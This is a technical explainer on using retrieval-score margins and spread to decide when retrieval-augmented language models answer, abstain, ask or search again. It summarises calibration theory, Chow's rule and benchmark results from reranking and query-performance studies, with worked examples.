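# Selective prediction in retrieval-augmented language models: using score margins to answer, abstain, ask or search again

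## Retrieval scores, margins and the choice not to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer with those documents in its prompt. Companies use RAG to get answers from material outside the model's training data, such as staff handbooks, case files, product manuals or recent news. Selective prediction, an older idea from classification theory, means that a system gives no output when its confidence falls below a threshold.

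The retrieval score links the two. The search component scores every candidate document and ranks the candidates by score. These scores require no extra computation and are available before the model starts writing. If the system could use them to detect when the evidence is too weak or too ambiguous to answer from, it could abstain, ask the user a question or search again instead of confidently giving a wrong answer.

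### From query to answer

Before any query arrives, the operator splits the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and builds an index over them. When a query comes in, the retriever scores the passages and returns the best ones, often 100 of them. Many systems then use a reranker, a second, slower model that rescores this short list. *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse et al., 2024) describes this pairing of retriever and reranker as the most common approach. The system puts the top few passages into the prompt with the query, and the language model uses both to generate an answer.

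A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipeline does not stop when the search fails, because the ranking has a top result even if every candidate is useless. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) starts from the observation that RAG pipelines always produce an answer, and that the ranked list contains no signal to later components that evidence is missing.

The language model does not reliably provide the warning either. Its basic training objective rewards plausible continuations of the text, whether or not they are true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model that lacks the answer therefore still tends to produce fluent, confident prose, because that is the most likely continuation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) identifies testing as another cause. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a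 wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score, and tuning models for these benchmarks encourages them to guess.

Retrieved text can make models less likely to abstain. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that adding retrieved passages cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suspect that any context at all raises the model's confidence. Those models date from 2024, but the problem persists. In August 2026, for *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 documents into three commercial RAG products and asked each product 1,000 questions three times. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 16.7% of those trials anyway,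 OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's in 98.1%, although the last two had been explicitly instructed to decline. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate the two lower rates, but sampling error does not explain the gap between those rates and Google's. Of the 53 answers from Google's product, 33 were correct, presumably from the model's memory.

Models' internal states carry some information about whether a question is answerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each of ten open models leaned towards starting an answer rather than an admission of ignorance. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Operators who use a model through an API often cannot read its internal states,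 but they can usually get the retrieval scores.

### What the scores measure

Three types of score are common. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still in wide use, counts shared words. For a query Q and a passage D it adds up, over the query terms t:

IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / average length)]

Here f(t, D) is the number of times term t occurs in passage D, |D| is the passage's length, and k₁ and b are constants that the operator sets. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few passages contain. The fraction grows with each repetition of a term but levels off, so the tenth mention adds much less than the second. The sum has no fixed maximum, so the best passage for a query of ten rare words can score far higher than the best passage for a query of two common ones, even when both passages answer their queries equally well.

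Cosine similarity comes from models that turn texts into vectors. A bi-encoder converts query and passage separately, which lets the operator compute all the passage vectors in advance. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, but the scores fall in different parts of that range for different models. Unrelated passages may score 0.7 with one model and 0.1 with another. The range of scores also varies from query to query within a single model. For this reason, according to *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023), no single threshold identifies the probably irrelevant documents for all queries.

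A cross-encoder, the usual type of reranker, reads the query and the passage as one text and returns a single number z. This is more accurate than encoding them separately but much slower, because the model must run once for every pair. Many implementations pass z through the logistic function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) to get a value between 0 and 1.

*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores that look like probabilities can be read as probabilities, using query-passage pairs that human assessors had judged. None of the seven models tested gave native scores that were reliable in this sense. Of the pairs that MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, scored above 0.9, only 42% were relevant. For Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 with a promise of calibrated probabilities, the figure was 66%.

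The reason lies in what ranking requires. A ranked list uses only the order of the scores, and a common training loss looks only at how the relevant passage compares with the other candidates for the same query:

loss = −log( e^s₊ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ )

where s₊ is the relevant passage's score and the sum runs over all candidates. Add a constant to every score for that query, and the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels. Training therefore leaves the level of the scores open, a property that Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, note for common ranking losses in general. The constant also drops out of the difference between two scores for one query, which is an argument for looking at differences rather than levels. The unit of the difference stays arbitrary, however. A gap of 0.05 can be wide in cosine similarity and negligible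 in BM25.

### Four meanings of a small margin

Three simple quantities summarise a ranked list. The top score, s1, is the score of the highest-ranked passage. The top-two margin, s1 − s2, is the difference between that score and the score of the second-ranked passage. The score spread is the distance between the top score and the rest of the list. Researchers compute it in several ways, and s1 − s25 is among the simplest. A large margin suggests a clear winner, but a small one is not necessarily a sign of doubt.

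The lists below are invented, as are the queries and the company handbook behind them. The scores are cosine similarities from one imaginary retriever.

| Query | The two leading passages | s1 | s2 | s3 | s25 | Margin | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is parental leave? | The handbook and a staff FAQ both give 90 days | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| When does the Cambridge office close? | One covers Cambridge in England, the other Cambridge in Massachusetts | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
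| What is the mileage rate for private cars? | One gives 40 cents, the other 52 cents, and neither has a date | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Does the company pay for a gym? | One describes the pension plan, the other the bicycle shed | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The margin is 0.01 in every case. For parental leave, the system should answer despite the small margin, because the two passages support the same answer. Near-duplicates often produce this pattern in real collections, where the same paragraph appears in several versions of a document or the operator has split the text into overlapping passages.

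The Cambridge query has two readings, and each passage answers one of them. Joren and colleagues discuss a similar case, where the question is what sport Mia plays and the passages describe two different Mias, one from New York and one from California. They count this context as sufficient because it contains an answer for either Mia. The system only needs to know which meaning the user intended, so asking the user fits better than abstaining.

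Asking the user would help little with the mileage rate, because employees who ask for the rate do not know which document is out of date. Searching again might find a policy with a date on it. If it doesn't, the system can report the conflict or abstain.

The handbook has nothing on gyms, and here the other two quantities help because the top score is low and the list is nearly flat. The system should abstain or try another source. But the numbers in the table are convenient, and in practice a passage can be on topic and still lack the fact in question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, lists this as a cause of false answers, alongside conflicting documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the retrieved text covered the right year, 2018, but not the fundraising that the question was about.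 Such a passage could well score 0.82 and lead the runner-up by 0.20, because a wide margin shows only that one passage matches the query better than the others do, not that it contains the answer.

The first three rows have identical scores, so no function of the scores can distinguish them. To choose between answering, asking and searching again in these cases, a system needs more information, such as the text of the passages.

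### Selective prediction

The formal treatment starts with a predictor and a rule for when to trust it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write the pair as (h, c), where h makes the prediction and the selection function c gives the probability of accepting it. In most RAG systems c is a plain threshold τ: answer if the confidence score is at least τ, otherwise abstain. Suppose an operator has N labelled queries, and N(τ) of them reach the threshold. Then

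coverage = N(τ) / N

selective risk = wrong answers among those N(τ) queries / N(τ)

In an invented example, ten queries ordered from highest to lowest confidence have these outcomes: right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Answering all ten gives a coverage of 1 and a selective risk of 0.40. A threshold that admits only the top six gives a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 1/6, about 0.17. Answering only the top three reduces the risk to zero but leaves 70% of the queries unanswered. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and a better confidence score gives a lower curve.

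The curve can rise as the threshold gets stricter. In the example, keeping only the top four queries raises the risk from 0.17 to 0.25, because the wrong answer in fourth place becomes a larger share of the answers given. If an operator picks a threshold where the risk is low by chance, the risk may be higher on new queries, and guarding against that takes extra statistical work.

An operator can define the goal by assigning a loss to abstaining, maximizing coverage at a given risk, or minimizing risk at a given coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy. The system makes its best prediction, accepts it when the expected loss is below a threshold, and rejects it when the loss is above. Only cases exactly at the threshold may need a random choice.

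Selective risk also depends on what counts as an error. Some studies of retrieval scores measure whether the needed passages were retrieved. Bacellar, for instance, requires all of them to be in the top five. Users care about whether the answer is correct, and a low risk of failed retrieval does not ensure a low risk of wrong answers. Joren and colleagues found that models answered a fair number of questions wrongly when the context was sufficient, and that the leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when it was not.

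### When to answer: Chow's rule

Where to put the threshold depends on what mistakes cost. C. K. Chow worked out the optimal rule in 1970, and the case with two actions takes only a few lines. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs W, and abstaining costs A. Then

expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × W

cost of abstaining = A

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when (1 − p) × W ≤ A, which rearranges to

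p ≥ 1 − A / W

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for a wrong answer, the system should answer when p is at least 0.9. The expected penalty for answering is 0.5 at p = 0.95 and 2 at p = 0.8, compared with 1 for abstaining. If the penalty for abstaining is at least as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is zero or below and the system should always answer.

The same rule appears in benchmark scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for an error. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 10 less, which matches the losses of 1 and 10. The penalty of 4 that do Rosario and colleagues use puts the threshold at 0.8.

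In this form, Chow's rule covers only answering and abstaining. Asking a clarifying question or searching again has its own penalty and may change p, so the 0.9 threshold is not enough to decide when either is worthwhile.

The rule also assumes that p is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that such probabilities can't be known exactly in practice, but the rule doesn't need exact values. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. Franc and colleagues show that a score only needs to rank inputs correctly by expected loss.

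The operator could therefore use the top-two margin without converting it into a probability, provided that queries with larger margins are more likely to end in a right answer. The operator would use a calibration set of labelled queries, set aside for the purpose, to find the margin at which the chance of being right reaches 0.9. That figure applies to a query at the threshold, and the average over all answered queries will normally be higher. The condition can fail, as in the handbook lists, where the parental-leave query and the mileage query have the same margin but very different chances of a right answer.

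### Good order and true probabilities

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten queries above include six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 20 of those pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

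A score is calibrated if 90% of the queries that receive a confidence of 0.9 succeed, and likewise for every other value. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, queries are sorted into bins by confidence, and the gap between average confidence and actual success rate is measured in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of queries in each bin.

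A score can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If every success gets 0.99 and every failure gets 0.98, the AUROC is perfect, but the probabilities for the failures are badly wrong. If 60% of queries succeed and the system reports 0.6 for each query, calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for deciding when to abstain.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a two-parameter correction (a slope and a shift) on 2,257 judged pairs from one year of a search competition and applied it unchanged to the competition two years later. Jev's calibration error fell from 0.211 to 0.100, but its AUROC stayed at 0.861 because such a correction never changes the order of the scores. An operator whose score does not separate successes from failures well needs a different score.

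The correction depends on the conditions under which it was made. On four collections from other fields, it raised Jev's average calibration error from 0.175 to 0.206. Calibration also depends on how the request is worded. When Dinzinger and colleagues asked Jev whether a passage answers the query, they measured a calibration error of 0.075. With a looser definition of relevance, the error was 0.224, although ranking quality hardly changed. These figures concern the probability that a single passage is relevant, whereas the p in Chow's rule is the probability that the final answer is right. An operator who wants to estimate p has to fit it on queries with graded answers.

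## The gap between first and second place: a test on 22 ranking models

The top-two margin can help decide when to abstain only if queries with larger margins more often get good results. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues published an early direct test of this in 2024, using 22 ranking models and six datasets. On average, the margin was the weakest of the four confidence scores they compared, but it was close to useless on one dataset and the best of the four on another. Much of this variation seems to depend on how many relevant passages a query has.

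### Ten candidates and their scores

The test assumes an operator who rents a reranker through an API and can see its scores but can't inspect or retrain the model. The confidence function can therefore use only the scores, and it must add almost no computing time. The system either returns the whole ranking or abstains, and the operator must be able to choose the abstention rate.

Three of the datasets are in English. AskUbuntu and StackOverflow consist of forum questions, and the task is to find earlier questions that duplicate a new one. SciDocs covers scientific papers. Alloprof is a French collection of educational questions and answers, CMedQAv1 has medical questions in Chinese, and MMARCO is used here in its Chinese edition of a well-known web search benchmark. The 22 models are 14 bi-encoders and 8 cross-encoders, with between 4 million and 560 million parameters. Most were trained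 only on English, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also ran them on the French and Chinese data, assuming that the scores would still contain usable patterns.

The test measures whether the scores can be used to detect a badly ordered list. Instead of using a retriever, the researchers drew up to five relevant passages per query at random from the dataset's own candidates and added random irrelevant ones to make ten. Every query therefore has at least one relevant passage among its candidates, so the test doesn't cover queries that the collection can't answer, like the one about the gym in the handbook example.

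### Four confidence functions

With the ten scores in descending order, s1 to s10, the four functions are:

- top score: s1
- standard deviation: √( Σⱼ (sⱼ − s̄)² / 10 ), where s̄ is the mean of the ten scores
- top-two margin: s1 − s2
- regression: β₀ + β₁s1 + β₂s2 + … + β₁₀s10

The standard deviation is one way to measure score spread. Like the top score and the margin, it requires no labelled data. The regression needs a calibration set in which people have marked the relevant passages for each query. The researchers run the reranker on every query i in that set, measure the quality mᵢ of the resulting ranking, and choose the weights that minimise

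Σᵢ (mᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼsᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

with λ = 0.1. The first term is the squared error of the predicted quality. The second is a penalty on large weights, which makes this a ridge regression and keeps a small calibration set from producing extreme values. For a new query, the system puts the ten sorted scores into the formula and uses the predicted quality as its confidence.

The top-two margin is a special case of this formula, with a weight of 1 on s1, −1 on s2 and zero on everything else. If the gap between first and second place is what matters in a dataset, fitting the weights to the labels can reveal this.

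The main measure of ranking quality is average precision. For each relevant passage, one computes the share of passages from the top of the list down to it that are relevant, and then averages these shares. If the relevant passages are in first and third place, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A second measure, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. Passages below that one don't affect it, so it is 1 in the same example.

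### Normalised AUC

To compare confidence functions, the researchers needed a number that doesn't depend on one threshold or on how good the reranker is. They use a normalised area under the curve (nAUC), which takes four steps to compute:

1. Raise the threshold step by step. At each step, record the abstention rate and the average quality of the rankings that the system still returns. Plot quality against abstention rate and take the area under the curve.
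2. Do the same for a system that abstains at random. Its average quality stays at the level without abstention, so its curve is flat.
3. Do the same for an oracle, an imaginary system that knows the true quality of every ranking and discards the worst ones first. No confidence function can do better.
4. Compute nAUC = (area − random area) / (oracle area − random area).

Suppose there are four queries, with average precisions of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and a confidence score that discards the 0.4 query first, then the 1.0 query, then the 0.6 query. The table gives the average quality of the remaining rankings, and the mean of each column replaces the area.

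| Queries still answered | Random | Confidence score | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The nAUC is (0.75 − 0.70) / (0.85 − 0.70), or 33%. Zero means that the score is no better than chance, 100% means that it matches the oracle, and a negative value means that abstaining at random would work better. Unlike AUROC, which only measures how well the score separates successes from failures, nAUC also takes into account how bad each ranking is. A drawback is that nAUC gives every abstention rate equal weight, even though few operators would accept a system that abstains on 80% of queries.

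### The margin on six datasets

The table shows the nAUC for average precision, in percent, averaged over the 22 models. The second column gives the average number of relevant passages among the ten candidates.

| Dataset | Relevant passages | Top score | Standard deviation | Top-two margin | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciDocs | 4.9 | 49.2 | 58.7 | 4.7 | 65.4 |
| AskUbuntu | 3.6 | 24.1 | 16.2 | 7.3 | 22.0 |
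| CMedQAv1 | 1.8 | 24.4 | 23.3 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Alloprof | 1.3 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 29.7 |
| StackOverflow | 1.2 | 20.7 | 24.6 | 35.7 | 42.6 |
| MMARCO | 1.1 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 34.0 |
| Average | | 27.5 | 28.5 | 21.5 | 37.4 |

All four functions beat random abstention on average, and the regression leads by almost nine points. However, the top score does slightly better than the regression on AskUbuntu, and the margin does better on MMARCO. Two more elaborate models trained on the same labels, a random forest and a small neural network, averaged 32.9 and 34.2, both below the regression.

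The margin's result on MMARCO is less reliable than it looks, because the dataset has only 100 queries and 80 of them went into the calibration set. The researchers did most of their detailed analyses with ember-v1, a bi-encoder with 335 million parameters. For this model, the margin's nAUC on MMARCO is 37.9 in the main results but 13.0 in a later comparison across datasets. The margin involves no fitting, so the difference presumably comes from testing on different queries. On StackOverflow, which has 2,980 queries, the two figures are 48.0 and 47.6, so that dataset provides better evidence that the margin can work well.

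### Why several relevant passages break the margin

The margin's results improve as the number of relevant passages per query falls, with only CMedQAv1 and Alloprof out of order. This is because a good reranker gives every relevant passage a high score, which leaves little gap between the top two. Suppose a query has five relevant passages, which the reranker scores at 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, while the best irrelevant one gets 0.45. The ranking is perfect, but the margin is only 0.01. For another query with five relevant passages, the reranker scores one at 0.80 and scatters the other four among the irrelevant ones, all between 0.50 and 0.60. That ranking is poor, but the margin is at least 0.20. A system that relies on the margin would abstain on the first query and answer the second.

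Six datasets can't establish this on their own, because they also differ in language, subject and task. Looking at one model at a time helps, because it holds the ranker constant. Multilingual-e5-large, a bi-encoder trained in 94 languages, has a margin nAUC of 2.8 on SciDocs and −16.2 on AskUbuntu, the two datasets with many relevant passages. On the other four it scores between 37.5 (Alloprof) and 87.2. The average over all models on Alloprof was only 19.3, probably in part because many of them rank French text poorly.

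If the explanation is right, the margin should work worst for the best rankers on SciDocs, because they give all the relevant passages similar scores. The three models with the highest average precision there (0.96) all have a negative nAUC for the margin, between −4.7 and −11.4. In total, the margin does worse than random abstention for eight of the 22 models. One of the weakest rankers on SciDocs reaches an nAUC of 56.3, which raises the average across all models from 2.3 to 4.7.

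Switching to reciprocal rank gives another check on the explanation. In the invented example, the poor ranking has a relevant passage in first place, so its reciprocal rank is 1 and answering is no longer a mistake. The perfect ranking still has a margin of 0.01, so the system would still abstain unnecessarily. If the explanation is right, the margin should therefore improve on datasets with many relevant passages but remain behind the other functions. Its nAUC rises from 4.7 to 41.3 on SciDocs and from 7.3 to 14.0 on AskUbuntu, and changes by at most 1.1 points on the other four datasets. Some of the rise on SciDocs is not specific to the margin, because the top score also rises there, from 49.2 to 80.2. The margin still trails each of the other three functions on SciDocs by about 39 points, as expected.

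The regression weights also fit this account. SciDocs has about five relevant passages per query, and the regression gives positive weights to the five highest scores and negative weights to the five lowest, so it compares the passages that should be relevant with those that should not. According to Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the weights for the other datasets also follow the number of relevant passages. With a single relevant passage, the regression compares the top score with the rest, which is close to the idea behind the top-two margin.

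The parental-leave query in the handbook example had a small margin for the same harmless reason. The results suggest that when a collection has many near-duplicates, a small margin between the top two results is not enough reason to abstain.

### Thresholds and labels

Even with a good nAUC, the operator still has to choose a threshold. The researchers tested how closely a chosen threshold produces the target abstention rate, using ember-v1 on StackOverflow. They set thresholds on the calibration set for target rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, applied them to other queries from the same dataset, and repeated this with 1,000 random seeds. With the regression, the achieved rate missed the target by an average of 1.1 percentage points at 10% and 90%, and 1.8 at 50%. Using the standard deviation instead worked equally well.

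The two functions differed more in how well the calibration set predicted ranking quality. At an abstention rate of 90%, the average precision on new queries was 3.1 points from the predicted level with the standard deviation and 1.5 points with the regression. Because these are average errors, an operator who wants a guarantee for new queries needs a stricter procedure for choosing the threshold.

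The regression needs few labels. With ember-v1, it began to outperform the standard deviation after 9 labelled queries on AskUbuntu, 12 on SciDocs, 19 on StackOverflow, 50 on CMedQAv1, 58 on Alloprof and 80 on MMARCO, an average of 38. Someone must judge all ten candidates for each query, so 38 queries require 380 judgements, perhaps a day or two of work for a person who knows the material. The researchers conclude that labelling around 50 queries is practical for a company.

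That conclusion depends on using the standard deviation as the baseline, which was the best label-free function on average but not on every dataset. On StackOverflow with ember-v1, the top-two margin had an nAUC of 48.0, against 31.7 for the standard deviation, so beating the standard deviation with 19 labels does not mean beating the margin, which needs no labels. On AskUbuntu, the regression reached 28.6 even with the full calibration set, below the 30.2 for the top score. The 80 labels reported for MMARCO were its whole calibration set.

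A few dozen labels are also too few to estimate the quality of the answered queries precisely. An operator with 38 labelled queries who abstains on half of them has 19 left, and one more failure raises the estimated failure rate by about five percentage points. Setting a target abstention rate is easier because, with fixed weights, it requires only an unlabelled log of past queries and their scores.

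The regression adds little computing time. On a laptop processor, it took about 0.1 milliseconds per query, while computing relevance scores with a small bi-encoder and precomputed passage vectors took 8 milliseconds. With a cross-encoder, the regression's share of the total would be even smaller.

### When the labels come from elsewhere

An operator without labels might want to use a regression fitted on another collection. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this, again with ember-v1, by fitting the regression on each dataset in turn and evaluating it on the other five. Its average nAUC was 27.8, about the same as the top score's (27.7) and lower than the standard deviation's (30.4). The regression no longer had the advantage it gained from labels on the target dataset, although it still did better than the margin (17.9).

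The results on StackOverflow show what makes a borrowed regression fail. With its own labels, the regression reaches 54.6 there.

| Source of the labels | Relevant passages per query | nAUC on StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|
| SciDocs | 4.9 | −10.0 |
| AskUbuntu | 3.6 | 26.5 |
| CMedQAv1 | 1.8 | 43.8 |
| Alloprof | 1.3 | 48.1 |
| MMARCO | 1.1 | 44.7 |

AskUbuntu is the closest to StackOverflow in language and subject, but its labels are much less useful than those from French homework questions or Chinese medicine. The number of relevant passages seems to matter more than language or subject. A regression trained on SciDocs counts high scores in places two to five as a good sign, but on StackOverflow the passages in those places are mostly irrelevant. The margin uses no labels and gets 47.6 on the same queries. Only the Alloprof regression beats it, by a small amount.

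The researchers point out that, in practice, the operator doesn't know how many relevant passages each query has. The number may also vary within a collection. For example, a staff handbook may cover parental leave in four places and the mileage rate in one, but the regression has to apply the same weights to both queries. Fresh labels from the operator's own collection give a reasonable compromise for the typical query, but they can't remove this problem.

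### Rankings are not answers

Across models and datasets, abstention also tended to be more effective, as measured by the regression's nAUC, when the reranker produced better rankings without it. Operators with a weak reranker therefore have more bad rankings to detect, and the scores they must use to detect them are less informative.

The test was also easier than real use in some respects. Relevant passages are probably easier to tell apart from random irrelevant ones than from the irrelevant ones in a retriever's top ten, which scored higher than the rest of the collection. The lists had only ten candidates, and the researchers leave longer lists of 50 or 100 to future work.

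More importantly, no language model wrote an answer in this test. Average precision penalises a ranking that puts the second relevant passage in seventh place, but the answer may still be right if the first passage contains the necessary fact. Reciprocal rank is a more relevant measure for such queries, and the margin again comes last on it, averaging 28.9 against 40.7 for the regression. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues note that the language model may disregard poor passages and so act as a final filter, and they leave the effect of abstention on complete RAG systems to later research.

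Studies from 2026 address parts of that question with newer models. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, tested large language models as rerankers and found that their stated confidence in their own rankings is far too high. Bacellar includes the top-two margin as a baseline for questions that need several passages, and the margin does worse than the top score in all five conditions. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested 11 retrievers and also checked whether the final answers were correct, but measured the gap between first and twenty-fifth place instead of the top-two margin.

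## Score level against score spread on 28 datasets

Common RAG software already lets operators act on retrieval scores, usually by setting a fixed minimum. LangChain's *as_retriever* method has an optional search mode that returns only passages above a relevance threshold, and its documentation uses 0.8 as the example. LlamaIndex's *Node Postprocessor* guide uses 0.75 in its example of a filter that drops weak matches. Google Cloud and OpenAI offer similar settings, although the default minimum in OpenAI's file search is 0, which removes nothing. A minimum score can also make a system abstain. According to Cloudflare's *Retrieval configuration*, AI Search generates no response if no passage reaches the threshold.

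A similarity score such as 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it. OpenAI's guide *Retrieval* gives the cosine similarities between the question "When did we go to the moon?" and three short texts. The best match, which dates the first lunar landing to July 1969, scores 0.65. A minimum score of 0.75 would discard all three texts.

Holdcroft and colleagues argue that the level of the top score is the wrong quantity to threshold, even if an operator chooses a better threshold for each model. They compared it with five measures of how the scores in a ranked list are distributed. AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, so a low AUROC for the top score means that no threshold would make it work well.

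### Judging a search by its own scores

The six measures come from query performance prediction, a branch of information retrieval that estimates how good search results are without asking people to judge the documents. Search engines have used such estimates to decide whether to add terms to a query and which retriever to use.

Pre-retrieval predictors use only the query and statistics about the collection. One of them averages the IDF of the query's words, assuming that rare words pick out the relevant documents better. Post-retrieval predictors also use the results and their scores. *RAQG-QPP* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) explains that these predictors assume the top documents are probably relevant if they stand clearly apart from the rest. The paper also notes that they work well for lexical retrievers such as BM25 but usually less well for neural ones, which often have bounded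 scores.

### Six measures on three short lists

For the k highest scores, s1 to sk, Holdcroft and colleagues define:

- top score: s1
- score gap: s1 − sk
- standard deviation: σ(k), computed over the k scores as in the reranking test
- normalised query commitment (NQC): σ(k) divided by the mean of the absolute scores
- maximum iterative deviation: the largest of σ(2), σ(3), …, σ(k)
- linearised score magnitude and variance (LSMV): s1 × σ(k)

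An invented example has k = 5 scores: 0.80, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50. Their mean is 0.60 and their squared deviations add up to 0.055, so the standard deviation is √(0.055 / 5) = 0.105. NQC is 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175, and LSMV is 0.80 × 0.105 = 0.084. The standard deviation is 0.100 for the first two scores, 0.108 for the first three, 0.103 for the first four and 0.105 for all five, so the maximum iterative deviation is 0.108.

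The table compares this list with two others that have the same top score. The last row gives the top-two margin, which is not one of the six measures.

| Measure | One clear winner: 0.80, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55, 0.50 | Two strong matches: 0.80, 0.79, 0.50, 0.46, 0.45 | Flat list: 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| s1 − s5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.105 | 0.160 | 0.014 |
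| NQC | 0.175 | 0.267 | 0.018 |
| Maximum iterative deviation | 0.108 | 0.160 | 0.014 |
| LSMV | 0.084 | 0.128 | 0.011 |
| Top-two margin | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The list with two strong matches and the flat list have the same top score and the same margin, but very different values of s1 − s5. Holdcroft and colleagues call s1 − sk the "Score Gap", but it measures spread, so their results for s1 − s25 are not evidence that the margin, s1 − s2, works.

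Adding the same constant to every score changes the top score, NQC and LSMV, but not s1 − sk or the two deviations. Doubling every score changes all six measures except NQC. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) describes the original NQC as dividing by the score that the query would get if the whole collection were a single document. Holdcroft and colleagues divide by the average of the top k scores instead, so their version needs only the ranked list.

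### Results for retrieval success

The experiment used 11 retrievers: BM25, seven general-purpose bi-encoders and three models built for queries that require reasoning. The 28 datasets come from three benchmarks. Four are from BEIR and cover science, finance and other subjects. Their queries mainly require a passage on the right topic. Twelve are from BRIGHT, and their queries require logical reasoning, such as finding the theorem that solves a mathematics problem. The other 12 are from TEMPO, where relevant passages must also meet conditions about time.

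In this experiment, retrieval succeeds if at least one relevant passage is in the top k. The researchers tried k = 5, 10, 25 and 50 and based their main results on 25. This standard is lenient, because a relevant passage ranked twentieth counts even if the language model receives only the top five, and one relevant passage counts as success even for questions that need several documents.

The table gives the AUROC for retrieval success at k = 25, for five of the retrievers and for the average of all 11.

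| Retriever | BEIR: s1 | BEIR: s1 − s25 | TEMPO: s1 | TEMPO: s1 − s25 | BRIGHT: s1 | BRIGHT: s1 − s25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.472 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| BGE | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.626 | 0.701 | 0.538 | 0.608 |
| Qwen | 0.698 | 0.787 | 0.536 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.653 |
| Instructor-Large | 0.583 | 0.724 | 0.563 | 0.664 | 0.534 | 0.619 |
| ReasonIR | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.520 | 0.611 |
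| Average of 11 | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.584 | 0.662 | 0.552 | 0.622 |

On BRIGHT, the top score's AUROC lies between 0.520 and 0.611 for all 11 retrievers, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The largest improvement over the top score is for Instructor-Large on BEIR, where the AUROC rises from 0.583 to 0.741 with LSMV and to 0.724 with s1 − s25. For every neural retriever, s1 − s25 does better than the top score on all three benchmarks.

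BM25 is different. On BEIR, its top score does slightly better than all five alternatives. On TEMPO, its top score is worse than guessing, s1 − s25 reaches only 0.526, and NQC is clearly the best measure at 0.602. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to the shape of BM25's score distribution. Part of the reason may be simpler. BM25 scores grow with the number of matching query words, so the differences between them grow too, and NQC cancels this effect by dividing by the average score.

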